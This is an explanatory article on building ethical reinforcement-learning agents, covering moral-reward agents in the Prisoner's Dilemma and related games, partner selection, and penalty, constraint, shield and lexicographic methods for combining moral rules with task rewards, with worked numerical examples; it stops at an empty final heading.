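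A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow suggests that no method will be free of such flaws. Under the theorem, a non-random voting system must be a dictatorship if it never picks an option that all voters like less than another, and never changes its choice because of an option it doesn't pick. Picking a theory at random for each decision, with chances equal to the credences, avoids the theorem but risks disaster. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% recommends pressing a doomsday button, there is a 63% chance that the agent will press it within 1,000 decisions.

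The experiments also exposed a problem with training a separate learning table for each virtue or theory. The Q-learning update assumes that the agent will make the best choice in the next state, so each table assumes that the agent will next choose the act its own theory rates highest. In one test, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. The utilitarian estimate favored the lie because it assumed that the push would follow, but the deontological theory then often outvoted the push, so the lie achieved nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman corrected this by updating each estimate with the act that the agent actually chooses next.

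These experiments used small grid worlds and one training run per variant, so they are better evidence of how the methods can fail than of how often they do. Voting also requires the designer to decide what counts as a separate theory. Under one version of proportional say that Ecoffet and Lehman rejected, splitting deontology into two variants that agreed about the case reversed the decision. Lists of virtues have the same problem. If kindness and equality have equal weights, splitting kindness into generosity and compassion and weighting all three virtues equally cuts equality's share from a half to a third.

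### Credences that depend on the situation

Ecoffet and Lehman keep the agent's credence in each theory fixed during a decision. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that this credence should depend on the circumstances and can differ between acts. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save either a patient or a supply of insulin that many others may need. The robot cannot predict well how much the insulin will matter, so Szabo and Modgil lower its credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

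This can lead the robot to reject an act that scores highest under every theory. For example, under act utilitarianism, saving the insulin scores 1 and saving the patient scores 0. Under a second, normally rule-based form of utilitarianism, they score 4 and 3. The credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for saving the insulin, and 0.13 and 0.87 for saving the patient. Saving the insulin gets a total of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and saving the patient gets 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot saves the patient even though saving the insulin scores higher under both theories.

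Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that the result need not be a mistake. But the result depends on where each theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both of the rule-based theory's scores leaves its preference unchanged, yet the insulin then wins by 1 to 0. It is hard to see why a choice between two acts should depend on a starting point that has no bearing on which act is better.

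Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, avoid a common scale by describing the situation in each theory's own terms, such as amounts of welfare for utilitarianism and duties for deontology. Their program plans a sequence of acts using hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson in which one imagines looking back on a decision from each possible outcome and asks whether it would still seem defensible. They tested the program on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

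## What do agents with these rewards do when they meet?

The formulas determine what each agent should do against an opponent whose behaviour is fixed, but neither agent's behaviour is fixed when both are learning. Tennant and colleagues therefore paired their six types of agent (selfish, utilitarian, deontological, equality, kind and mixed) in every combination, including each type with itself. Each of the 21 pairs played each of the three games in 100 separate runs.

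Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.9 and a share of random moves that fell steadily from 100% to zero. The mixed agent gave its two virtues equal weight. The main results are the percentages of the 100 runs that ended with each combination of moves by the pair. In the table, "the cooperative four" are the utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents.

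| Pair | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooperative four with one another | Both cooperate: 100% | Both cooperate: 100% | Both cooperate: 100% |
| Selfish with any of the four | Selfish agent exploits: 100% | Both cooperate: over 40%. Selfish agent exploits: about 56% | Both cooperate: over 55%. Selfish agent exploits: up to 43% |
| Selfish with selfish | Both defect: 100% | Both cooperate: 21%. Both defect: 25% at most | Both defect: 36% |
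| Selfish with equality | Both defect: 100% | Both cooperate: 34% | Both cooperate: 45%. Both defect: 42% |
| Equality with equality | Both defect: 50% | Both defect: 40% | Both defect: 48% |
| Equality with any of the four | Equality agent exploits: 15–20% | Equality agent exploits in some runs | Both cooperate: 83%. Equality agent exploits: 13% |

### Cooperative and easy to exploit

The four cooperative agents never defected in the final round, in any game or with any partner. With a selfish partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they earned 1 point a round while the selfish agent earned 4. Two selfish agents playing each other earned 2 each.

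Three of the four agents, the utilitarian, kind and mixed ones, have rewards that favour cooperating even with an exploiter. They have learned these rewards correctly, so more training would not protect them. The deontological agent's reward favours neither move after a defection. Against a program that always defected, the deontological agent defected in about half the runs in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, while the other three cooperated every time.

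An exploited program earns 1 point while its opponent earns 4. A utilitarian could see nothing wrong with this, since the total of 5 is higher than the 4 they would produce if the exploited program defected back. But the exploited program's owner has a reason to replace it with a selfish one, and the total would then fall to 4.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built agents that begin by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation and then try to return to mutual cooperation. Retaliation of this kind would have helped Tennant and colleagues' 2023 moral agents only a little in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When their selfish agent played a fixed tit-for-tat program, it defected in all 100 runs, even though steady cooperation would have given it a higher return, as it would against an opponent that never forgives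 a defection. A moral agent that retaliated against this learner would probably have earned 2 points a round instead of 1, without getting it to cooperate.

### The first rounds decide a lot

Why did the selfish agent always defect in one game and only sometimes in the other two? At the start of a run every opponent moves at random, so each agent first learns which move pays best against a coin toss. These averages follow from the payoffs and formulas:

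| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate / defect | Volunteer's Dilemma: cooperate / defect | Stag Hunt: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Utilitarian | 5.5 / 4.5 | 7.5 / 4.5 | 7.5 / 4.5 |
| Deontological | 0 / −2.5 | 0 / −2.5 | 0 / −2.5 |
| Equality | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| Kind | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Mixed | 0.85 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.39 | 0.85 / 0.35 |

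When one move is clearly better in this table, the agent ended up choosing it in every run with another learner. The runs usually split between the two moves when they tie, except that the equality agent always defected with a selfish partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Some of the splits are mistakes. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a selfish agent whose partner always cooperates earns 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, yet it cooperated in more than 40% of runs. In the Stag Hunt these payoffs are reversed, yet it defected in up to 43% of runs, so "exploitation" there also lowered the exploiter's own payoff. Against a fixed program that cooperated from the first round, the same selfish agent found the better move in both games.

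This probably happens because an agent updates the entry for its favourite move much more often than the entry for the other. If it favours the wrong move while its partner is still moving at random, its estimate for the better move can stay out of date until the random moves end. Tennant and colleagues attribute the selfish agent's cooperation in the Volunteer's Dilemma to the game's payoffs. The payoffs do matter, because they produce the tie, but we should not conclude that the selfish agent had learned a reason to volunteer.

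### Why equality agents defect together

The equality agent has no early preference in any game. It gets the full reward when it matches its partner's move, and while the partner moves at random, either move matches about half the time. Its later behavior depends on which move the partner settles on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner settles on defecting, so the equality agent learns to defect too, which protects it from exploitation.

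Two equality agents each try to match the other, and they earn the same reward from mutual cooperation as from mutual defection, so chance decides the outcome. They ended in mutual defection in 40% to 50% of runs. The same happened when an equality agent played against tit for tat, which also copies its partner. About half of those runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt ended in mutual defection.

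The equality agent exploits cooperative partners for another reason, which is that it needs more training. Its best response to a steady cooperator is to cooperate, so Tennant and colleagues looked at its last 20 moves against a utilitarian agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 11% of runs the equality agent was still switching between cooperating and defecting, and in 9% it always defected. When they extended the runs to 50,000 rounds, the equality agent cooperated with the utilitarian, deontological and kind agents in every run of all three games. Longer training does not, however, make two equality agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

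### Measuring the results

To judge the effects on both players, Tennant and colleagues summed three measures over all 10,000 rounds: the pair's total payoff, the equality of their payoffs, and the lower of the two payoffs. The first two are the same as the utilitarian and equality rewards, so they also measure how well the utilitarian and equality agents achieved their own aims.

Any pair drawn from the four cooperative agents (utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed) did best on all three measures. The utilitarian agent produced no higher totals than the other three, although it was the only one of the four rewarded for the total. The equality agent produced less equality than these four because it exploited some partners before it had finished learning. Rewarding a result directly therefore did not always produce more of it. Kind agents earned equal shares with each other without being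 rewarded for equality, because two players who always cooperate in these games earn the same.

Two agents that cooperate whenever they aren't moving at random should together collect about 78,000 points in the Stag Hunt, 72,000 in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 55,000 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennant and colleagues, however, describe the total as lowest in the Stag Hunt and highest in the Volunteer's Dilemma. This can't be right in points for the cooperative pairs, but it does fit if each total is read as a position between the lowest and highest possible in its game, which is how the paper's charts colour the totals.

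### When agents explore less

In an appendix, Tennant and colleagues kept the share of random moves at 5% throughout and had each agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma against another of the same type. Pairs of selfish agents now ended in mutual defection in a third of runs, and in the rest one agent exploited the other. Pairs of utilitarian agents and pairs of equality agents ended in each of the four possible combinations of moves about a quarter of the time. Pairs of deontological agents and pairs of kind agents still learned to cooperate.

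In one sense, this is an advantage of rewarding acts over rewarding outcomes. A utilitarian agent gets at least 4 points for anything it does in this game, so whichever move it tries first rises above zero in its table, while the untried move stays at zero and looks worse. The agent makes its less favoured move only about 250 times in 10,000 rounds, too few for that move's entry to catch up. The deontological agent avoids this problem because a single penalty makes cooperating look better, and the kind agent avoids it because only cooperating earns it a reward.

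This difference, though, depends on starting the table with zeros. A standard remedy is to start every entry above the highest return the agent could get. Each move then returns less than its entry when first tried, so the agent tries the other. With this table, the utilitarian agent would probably learn to cooperate too. The experiment shows that a rule with a clear penalty is easier to learn under poor conditions.

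Tennant and colleagues report that the utilitarian, deontological and mixed agents earned less moral reward against selfish and equality partners than against the others. The formulas imply this for the utilitarian and mixed agents, but they imply the opposite for the deontological agent, which is penalised only for defecting after its partner has cooperated. A selfish partner rarely cooperates, so the agent has fewer chances to be penalised. If it defects only when it moves at random, it should lose about 8,300 points over a run with a cooperative partner and about 4,200 with a selfish one. This difference did not affect the agent's behaviour in the pairwise study, because it could not choose its partner.

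### Sixteen agents that choose their partners

In the 2024 study, Tennant and colleagues gave agents that choice. They had a population of 16 agents play a harsher Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent observes the last moves of the other 15, picks one of them and plays a single round with it. Each episode therefore has 16 games, and a popular agent may play in many of them. When it plays, an agent observes only its partner's last move. Each agent has two neural networks, one for picking partners and one for playing, and both learn from the reward earned in the game. The discount factor is 0.99. Throughout the run, agents make 10% of their picks and 5% of their moves at random.

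The study leaves out the mixed agent and adds four antisocial ones, whose rewards are inversions of the moral rewards. The malicious deontological agent gets 5 for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, and 0 otherwise. The other three depend only on the moves in the current round:

| Reward | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates, other defects | Agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
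|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utilitarian: minus the total payoff | −6 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Inequality: difference between the payoffs divided by their sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aggression: 5 for defecting | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Agents trained on inverted moral rewards do not always exploit their partners. The inequality agent gets its full reward whether it exploits its partner or is exploited, so it can do well by cooperating with a defector. Selfish agents often picked it as a partner, probably for that reason. The anti-utilitarian agent gets its highest reward when both players defect, which earns it 1 point in the game.

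The selfish agent brings the number of types to nine. Tennant and colleagues built nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one of each other type, and ran each population 20 times.

### Where the 70% comes from

Cooperation was highest in populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, at about 70% by the end. It settled at about 60% with a deontological majority. It was lower still with an equality or inequality majority, and lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority.

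The makeup of the populations explains much of these figures. The utilitarian, deontological and kind agents all learned to cooperate almost always. In a population where one of these types has the majority, the three types together make up ten of the 16 agents, or 62.5%, and the equality and inequality agents cooperate some of the time. So 70% is roughly what one would expect if the majority had no influence on the other agents. Tennant and colleagues found that most types, except the equality and inequality agents, did behave much the same in every population.

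The three cooperative types learned at different speeds. Deontological agents cooperated almost fully very early. The population with a kind majority reached a high level of cooperation early, fell back to about 60% around episode 9,000 and settled at 70% by about episode 13,000. The population with a utilitarian majority stayed near 60% for the first 10,000 episodes, then rose to 70%.

Tennant and colleagues say the kind agents lapsed because defecting still made an agent more likely to be picked. It is hard to see how being picked more often could have rewarded them. When an agent plays several games in an episode, the published algorithm averages what the agent learns from them, so extra games do not raise its estimated return.

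The discount factor suggests another explanation. At γ = 0.99, a kind agent that always cooperates has a return of 500, and one that defects once and then cooperates has a return of 495, so the network has to detect a difference of 1%. For a utilitarian agent among cooperators, the returns are 600 and 598, a difference of about 0.3%. For a deontological agent they are 0 and −5, and any penalty is easy to detect because the return is otherwise zero. This matches the order in which the three types learned. It also fits the finding that smaller values of ξ did not change the overall results, since scaling down every reward leaves these proportions unchanged.

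### Choosing a partner one cannot wrong

With a deontological majority, ten of the 16 agents were again reliable cooperators, but cooperation was ten points lower. This was because the deontological agents mostly chose to play with the aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents, which repeatedly defected against them. Defectors therefore took part in far more games.

According to Tennant and colleagues, the deontological agents chose defectors as partners because always picking a defector gave them the least chance of breaking their norm.

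The formula supports this explanation once random moves are taken into account. An agent that never defected would get 0 from any partner and would have no reason to avoid cooperators. But these agents moved at random 5% of the time, and half of those moves were defections. As a result, they lose an average of 0.125 points a game with a partner who had just cooperated and nothing with one who had just defected. The difference is tiny, but nothing else in the deontological reward could outweigh it. The loss was much larger early in training, when the agents still defected often.

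The deontological reward is the same whether an agent keeps a duty or avoids having one. A person who never makes promises, for fear of breaking one, follows the same logic. Most people would say this person has misunderstood what promises are for.

A designer could instead give 5 points for cooperating with a partner who has just cooperated, and take nothing away for defecting. When the partner is fixed, both versions teach an agent to answer cooperation with cooperation. When agents choose their partners, the penalty encourages them to avoid cooperators, whereas the bonus encourages them to seek cooperators out, because they gain from having duties to fulfil. The malicious deontological agent gives some evidence of this, since its reward is positive and depends on the partner having cooperated, and it learned to avoid selfish agents and look for cooperators.

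The deontological agents earned the lowest game payoffs of all nine types, but their moral reward was often high, especially in the population where they were the majority. The aggressive and anti-utilitarian agents earned especially high game payoffs in that population. Tennant and colleagues conclude that agents with such a narrow norm risk promoting antisocial agents and inequality.

No agent in that population penalised the exploiters. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) suggests that this matters. In its simulations, when agents could punish one another but not choose partners, cooperation rose for a while and then free-riding returned. Cooperation ended up higher when agents could also choose partners, because they came to prefer those who cooperated and punished fairly.

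### Who has a reason to avoid defectors?

Tennant and colleagues based their selection mechanism on a 2020 study by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, in which a population of purely selfish agents came to cooperate because they could choose their partners. The idea is that selfish agents prefer partners who cooperate, so an agent benefits from cooperating. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves mathematically that two selection rules promote cooperation under another learning method, provided the agents vary enough.

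The 2024 populations were diverse, yet selfish agents mostly defected in nearly all of them. One reason may be that few types gain from avoiding defectors. Based on the reward formulas, only the selfish, utilitarian and malicious deontological agents get more reward with a cooperative partner. The kind and aggressive agents get the same reward with any partner. The equality and inequality agents need a predictable partner, whether it steadily cooperates or steadily defects. The deontological and anti-utilitarian agents do better with defectors. In the population with a selfish majority, most other types picked selfish agents about as often as they picked other agents.

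The exception was the population with an equality majority, where the selfish agent cooperated close to 40% of the time. With a utilitarian majority, its cooperation had fallen to 10% by the second half of training. The equality agents also cooperated about 40% of the time, and Tennant and colleagues infer that this drove the selfish agent to do the same.

Utilitarian agents cooperated far more but had less effect, so a partner's cooperation alone can't be the reason. Equality agents differ because they try to match their partner's move. Their only clue to a partner's next move is its last one, so they should tend to cooperate with an agent that has just cooperated and defect against one that has just defected. If they matched perfectly, a selfish agent would get 3 points a game for steady cooperation and 1 for steady defection. Among utilitarian agents, it would get 3 for cooperating and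 4 for defecting. The equality agents may thus have made defection earn fewer points than cooperation, which the kinder types never do.

The selfish agent could not learn this connection properly because its state does not include its own last move. It could only learn whether cooperating had recently brought high or low rewards. This may partly explain why cooperation rose and fell more in this population than in the others.

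The population's equality score was the highest of the nine but stayed below 0.7. With these payoffs, any game in which one player exploits the other scores 0, so more than 30% of games were exploitative. The rest were split equally between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The aggressive and anti-utilitarian majorities also scored well on equality, because so many of their games ended in mutual defection. The lower of the two players' payoffs distinguishes the populations better. It averaged about 1.5 with a utilitarian or kind majority and was also high with an equality majority, but stayed between 0.5 and 1 in the other six populations.

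### The limits of two moves

Games this small are useful because we can work out the best move by hand and compare it with what the agent did. That comparison shows that a selfish agent has made a mistake when it deserts a stag hunt. In a large simulated world, the same behaviour might look like a preference.

However, these experiments do little to distinguish the moral theories. The four cooperative agents behave identically with one another, so an observer could not tell them apart from their final moves alone. The deontological agent stands out when it plays a permanent defector or when agents can choose their partners. The Prisoner's Dilemma in which exploiting yields 7 would distinguish the utilitarian agent from the kind one, but neither study included such a game.

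In a game with only two moves, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent also can't partly meet a moral requirement. In a public goods game, where each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, an agent can contribute a little, half or everything. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models as players and found more cooperation in a public goods game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It gives partial contributions as one possible reason.

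Neither study stopped an agent's learning after training and then paired it with agents it had not met, a further limit that would apply to larger games too. In the pairwise study, Tennant and colleagues judged each agent by its behaviour towards the partner it had trained with. In the population study, the agents were still learning when the measurements ended.

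## How can a moral reward be combined with an ordinary task?

The moral agents of 2023 and 2024 had no task besides earning their moral reward. Most useful machines do have one. A delivery robot, for example, should deliver parcels and also avoid running into people. The simplest way to reward both is to keep the game reward and subtract a penalty for breaching a norm:

R = game reward − ξ if the agent breaches the norm

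R = game reward otherwise

Tennant and colleagues later used a sum of this kind to train language models.

Suppose the norm is again not to defect against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperates. The agent gets 3 points for cooperating and 4 minus the penalty ξ for defecting. Defecting gains 1 point before the penalty, so any ξ above 1 deters it. With ξ = 0.5, the agent still gets more by defecting, 3.5 points a round instead of 3. When the agent learned from the penalty alone, a ξ of 0.01 was enough to deter defection.

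### A price or a prohibition

With a penalty of 0.5, the agent breaches the norm whenever doing so gains more than 0.5. A prohibition would rule out the breach however much it gained. A penalty of 3 produces the same behaviour as a prohibition in this game, but a large enough gain would still outweigh it. If the payoff for exploiting rises from 4 to 7, defecting against a cooperator gains 4 points, and the agent defects despite the penalty. If the payoff rises to 9, the gain is 6, and even Tennant and colleagues' penalty of 5 is too small.

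The threshold of 1 also applies only if a breach has no later effects. With γ = 0.9, a breach that brought an extra point in that round and every later one would be worth 10 points, so ξ would have to be above 10.

Risk creates a similar problem. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point and has a 10% chance of causing a breach. With ξ = 5, the expected penalty is only 0.5, so the agent takes the shortcut. A penalty of 20 would deter the agent at that level of risk, but not if the chance of a breach were 1%. Tolerating some risk is not always a defect, since a robot that accepted no risk of hitting someone could not leave the depot.

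### When a large enough penalty exists

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, proved that any finite environment where the agent can behave ethically has a penalty large enough to make ethical behaviour optimal. Their agent has a task reward, a negative reward for breaching norms and a positive reward for praiseworthy acts. One weight multiplies both moral rewards, and the agent learns from the sum of all three rewards.

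In their example, an agent walking to a goal finds garbage in its way. It loses 1 point per step and gets 20 at the goal. Throwing the garbage at another agent brings a moral penalty of 10, and pushing it into a bin brings a moral reward of 10. Three policies can be best, depending on the weight:

| Policy | Task return | Return for norms | Return for praiseworthy acts | Best if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
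| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Keeps the norm but does not use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | Between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Puts the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

Throwing the garbage raises the task return by 2.4, from 2.27 to 4.67. The penalty is 10 times the weight, so the weight must be above 0.24 to deter throwing. The same reasoning gave the threshold of 1 for ξ.

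The proof generalises this comparison. An ethical policy earns more moral reward than an unethical one, so it has the higher total reward once the weight on moral reward passes some threshold. The threshold depends on the unethical policy, but a finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so one threshold is the highest. Any weight above it puts the ethical policy ahead of all the unethical ones.

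Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues summarise their condition as "ought implies can", but it is stricter than that because it requires a single policy to earn the highest possible return both for norms and for praiseworthy acts. If the agent could reach the bin only by hitting the other agent with the garbage, no policy could do this and the theorem would not apply.

The guarantee also covers only the best policy for the combined reward, so the agent has to learn a good enough approximation of that policy, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes in restating the result. To calculate the weight, the designer's program must first work out the returns of the competing policies, which means largely solving the environment before the agent starts learning.

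Agents make random moves while they learn, and some of these can incur penalties by accident. If a designer skips the calculation and sets ξ to a million, a few such penalties can hide the small differences in reward between doing the task well and doing it badly.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) later extended the guarantee to several agents learning together.

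### Letting training set the penalty

Designers may find it easier to say how many breaches they can tolerate than what a breach should cost. They can then ask for the highest average task return that keeps the average number of breaches per episode at or below a cap, d. (An episode is one complete run of the task.) The usual method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, adjusts the penalty during training:

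R = game reward − λ × number of breaches

λ ← λ + η × (average breaches per episode − d), but never below 0

The penalty λ (lambda) rises when the agent's average number of breaches is above the cap and falls when it is below. The step size η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. If the cap is 0.5, the agent averages 0.9 breaches and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.04.

Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner who always cooperates, and the cap is 50 defections. While λ is below 1, the agent maximizes its reward by always defecting, so λ rises. Once λ is above 1, the agent maximizes its reward by never defecting, so λ falls. λ ends up moving around 1, the threshold we calculated by hand. With a cap of 0, λ can never fall, and it keeps rising until the defections stop.

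The method still relies on a penalty for each breach, but the designer no longer has to guess its size. However, the agent commits breaches while the penalty is still too low, which matters if it trains among real people. The cap also applies to the average number of breaches per episode, so one breach in every second episode and five breaches in every tenth both satisfy a cap of 0.5.

### Blocking the act

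Another approach is to use a shield, a program that checks each act before the agent performs it and replaces any that a rule forbids. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a shield enforcing a rule against defecting on a player who has just cooperated would leave cooperation as the only move in that situation. The agent would then cooperate however much it could gain by defecting, and the rule would apply from the first round of training.

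A shield has to check beyond the next act. Otherwise, a car can reach a speed at which it will hit someone whether it brakes or swerves. The shield therefore needs a reliable model of what each act leads to. Ghasemi and Crowley add that rules encoded in advance work poorly in ambiguous or changing conditions.

Ghasemi and Crowley, and Singh and colleagues, also object that shields do not improve the agent's own dispositions. If someone removes the shield and the agent keeps learning, it can soon discover that defecting brings more reward. A designer who cares only about conduct may not mind, provided the shield stays on. Ghasemi and Crowley's proposed design keeps a hard filter for non-negotiable constraints, followed by a second component that chooses between a virtue-oriented policy and a utilitarian one. They present this as a conceptual framework and have not tested it.

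### Switching between two policies

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, built an agent that switches between policies. It plays Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each dot earns 10 points, and winning earns 500. Special capsules make the ghosts harmless for a while. Eating a ghost during that time earns 200 points, but the norm is not to eat ghosts.

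One policy learned from the game reward and averaged 1,676 points. The other learned from 100 demonstrations of play that avoided eating ghosts. It trained on a reward function found through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. This second policy averaged 1,269 points, 24% less than the first, and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game.

A third program, the orchestrator, chooses which policy makes the next move, based only on the distance to the nearest harmless ghost. It learns from a weighted average of the two rewards, including each policy's expected future return. With moderate weights, it learned to use the high-scoring policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, then the ghost-avoiding policy while the ghosts stayed harmless.

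This makes the agent easier to understand, since an observer can see which policy is in control, but the norm must still be weighted against the task. With a weight of up to 0.215 on the norm, the agent ate many ghosts, and with a weight above 0.22 it ate almost none. The demonstrations also depended on a numerical penalty. Noothigattu and colleagues had no human players, so they generated the demonstrations with a policy trained to lose 1,000 points for each ghost it ate, plus 3% random moves to imitate human error. The reward learned from these demonstrations also includes points for dots and for winning, a mixture that Knoks and Slavkovik criticise.

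Each policy's estimates also assume that it will stay in control, which caused problems in Ecoffet and Lehman's voting experiments. The high-scoring policy may steer Pac-Man to a capsule so that he can hunt ghosts, but the other policy may take over once he has eaten it.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the same game to study how a program can identify breaches. It replaces the simple ban on eating ghosts with a more complex set of norms about benevolence and uses a theorem prover to work out what they require. The trained agent behaved like the "vegan" Pac-Man of earlier work.

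### Ranking values

A designer can also rank the values. The agent then maximizes the first value and uses the second only to choose among policies that tie on the first. Such rankings are called lexicographic because words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, with the second letter mattering only when the first letters match.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines lexicographic optimization as a series of filters on policies, one for each value in order of priority. The first filter keeps every policy whose return on the top value is within a chosen distance, called the slack, of the best return. The second applies the same test to the second value, using only the policies that remain, and so on.

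In the garbage example, suppose norms rank first, the task second and praiseworthy acts third. With no slack, the first filter removes the policy that throws the garbage. The second filter then picks the policy that keeps the norm and ignores the bin, because it scores 2.27 on the task, compared with 0.59 for using the bin. If praiseworthy acts rank above the task, the agent uses the bin. With a slack of 10 on norms and the task in second place, throwing the garbage passes the first filter and wins. Slack therefore differs from a penalty weighed against task reward, because breaches within the slack go unpenalised and no gain on the task can justify going beyond it.

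*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) treats a simulated car's own task, reaching its destination, as one more value but never ranks it first. Pedestrian safety comes first, then comfort, which means avoiding bumps, and then the task. The best policy under this ranking hits nobody and avoids every bump, but it earns 6 for the task, compared with 10 for a policy that considers only the task.

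They also proved that weights can reproduce any ranking in a finite environment, so an ordinary learning program can learn the right policy from a single number. For the car, their algorithm gave safety a weight of 0.55, comfort 0.75 and the task 1. Safety ranks highest but has the smallest weight because the weights only have to make the right policy score highest in this environment, not measure how much each value matters.

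With finitely many policies, a large enough weight on safety always puts it first, because there is a smallest nonzero gap in safety between them. If that gap is 0.001 and the most the car can gain elsewhere is 10 points, a safety weight above 10,000 is enough. If the gaps can be as small as you like, no weight is large enough. This is consistent with *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026), which points out that no utility function can represent a lexicographic ranking in general.

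The calculation time rises steeply with the number of values. In a test world with seven positions along each dimension, the algorithm took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and nearly 5 hours for seven.

Strict rankings can also produce absurd behaviour. If comfort ranks above the task, the car should take any detour, however long, to avoid one bump. Somebody has to choose the order, and Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* that changing it changes the behaviour.

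### Before or after averaging

Suppose a designer will tolerate one breach per episode. The reward is the episode's game return minus 1 point for each breach, but the game return is counted as zero if there is more than one breach. Two agents both average 34 points and one breach per episode. The first commits one breach in every episode, while the second commits none in nine episodes and then ten in the next.

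If we average first and then apply the rule, both agents score 34 − 1 = 33. If we apply the rule to each episode and then average, their scores differ. The first agent still scores 33, but the second gets 34 for each clean episode and −10 for the bad one, an average of 29.6.

Rodriguez-Soto gives examples of when each order makes sense. A commuter who drives the same route every day cares about the average travel time over months. A patient who can choose a treatment only once has no other results to average with the first.

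The order makes no difference for a weighted sum. If the reward is the game return minus 1 per breach, both agents score 33 in either order. No fixed weight can therefore make an agent spread its breaches evenly, and neither can a cap on the average.

### Four methods in Craftax

Singh and colleagues tested how much this matters in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. They defined three dilemmas:

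- No Killing: killing a harmless creature, such as a cow, is a breach, though the agent can farm plants for food.
- Sustainability: each unit of wood beyond eight per episode is a breach.
- Proportional Force: killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away is a breach.

They compared four training methods. The first subtracts 10 points per breach, and in some versions also ends the episode after the first or fourth breach. The second multiplies that penalty by a weight between 0.1 and 10. The third is the Lagrangian method, with the average number of breaches capped at values from 0.5 to 4. The fourth sets a budget for each episode, using a smooth version of the rule in the example above.

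To train on the budget, Singh and colleagues reward each step by how much it changes the episode's score so far. If an agent has earned 20 points and killed one cow, its score is about 19. A second kill lowers the score to about −2, so the reward for that step is −21, and points earned afterwards add almost nothing to the score. By killing a second cow, the agent gains only about 2.5 points but loses the whole episode's return. The agent must also observe its running totals to tell a first breach from a second.

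Singh and colleagues did 183 training runs of a billion steps each, three per setting. They then tested every agent in the same world with the penalties switched off, and counted all breaches over about 2,400 episodes per setting.

An agent with no moral reward earned 37.1 points per episode and killed harmless creatures in 95% of its No Killing episodes. Almost eliminating the killing cost every method 5 to 6 points, about 16% of the return. For looser limits too, the methods gave much the same average return for a given average rate of breaches. The differences appeared in how the breaches were spread:

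| Method in No Killing | Average return | Episodes with more than one breach | Average breaches in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one breach per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average cap of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Linear weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The budget agent killed something in roughly half its episodes, so the worst tenth of its episodes would average exactly 1 kill if it never went over budget. The extra 0.04 comes from the few episodes with two kills.

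Compared with the unconstrained agent, the budget agent lost 2.9 points and the Lagrangian agent lost 2.7. This difference is well within the margin of error, so the tighter limit caused no measurable extra loss. The extra information did not explain the result either, since a linear agent that could also see its running totals averaged 1.12 breaches in its worst tenth, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary linear agent with a similar return.

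### How strong is the evidence?

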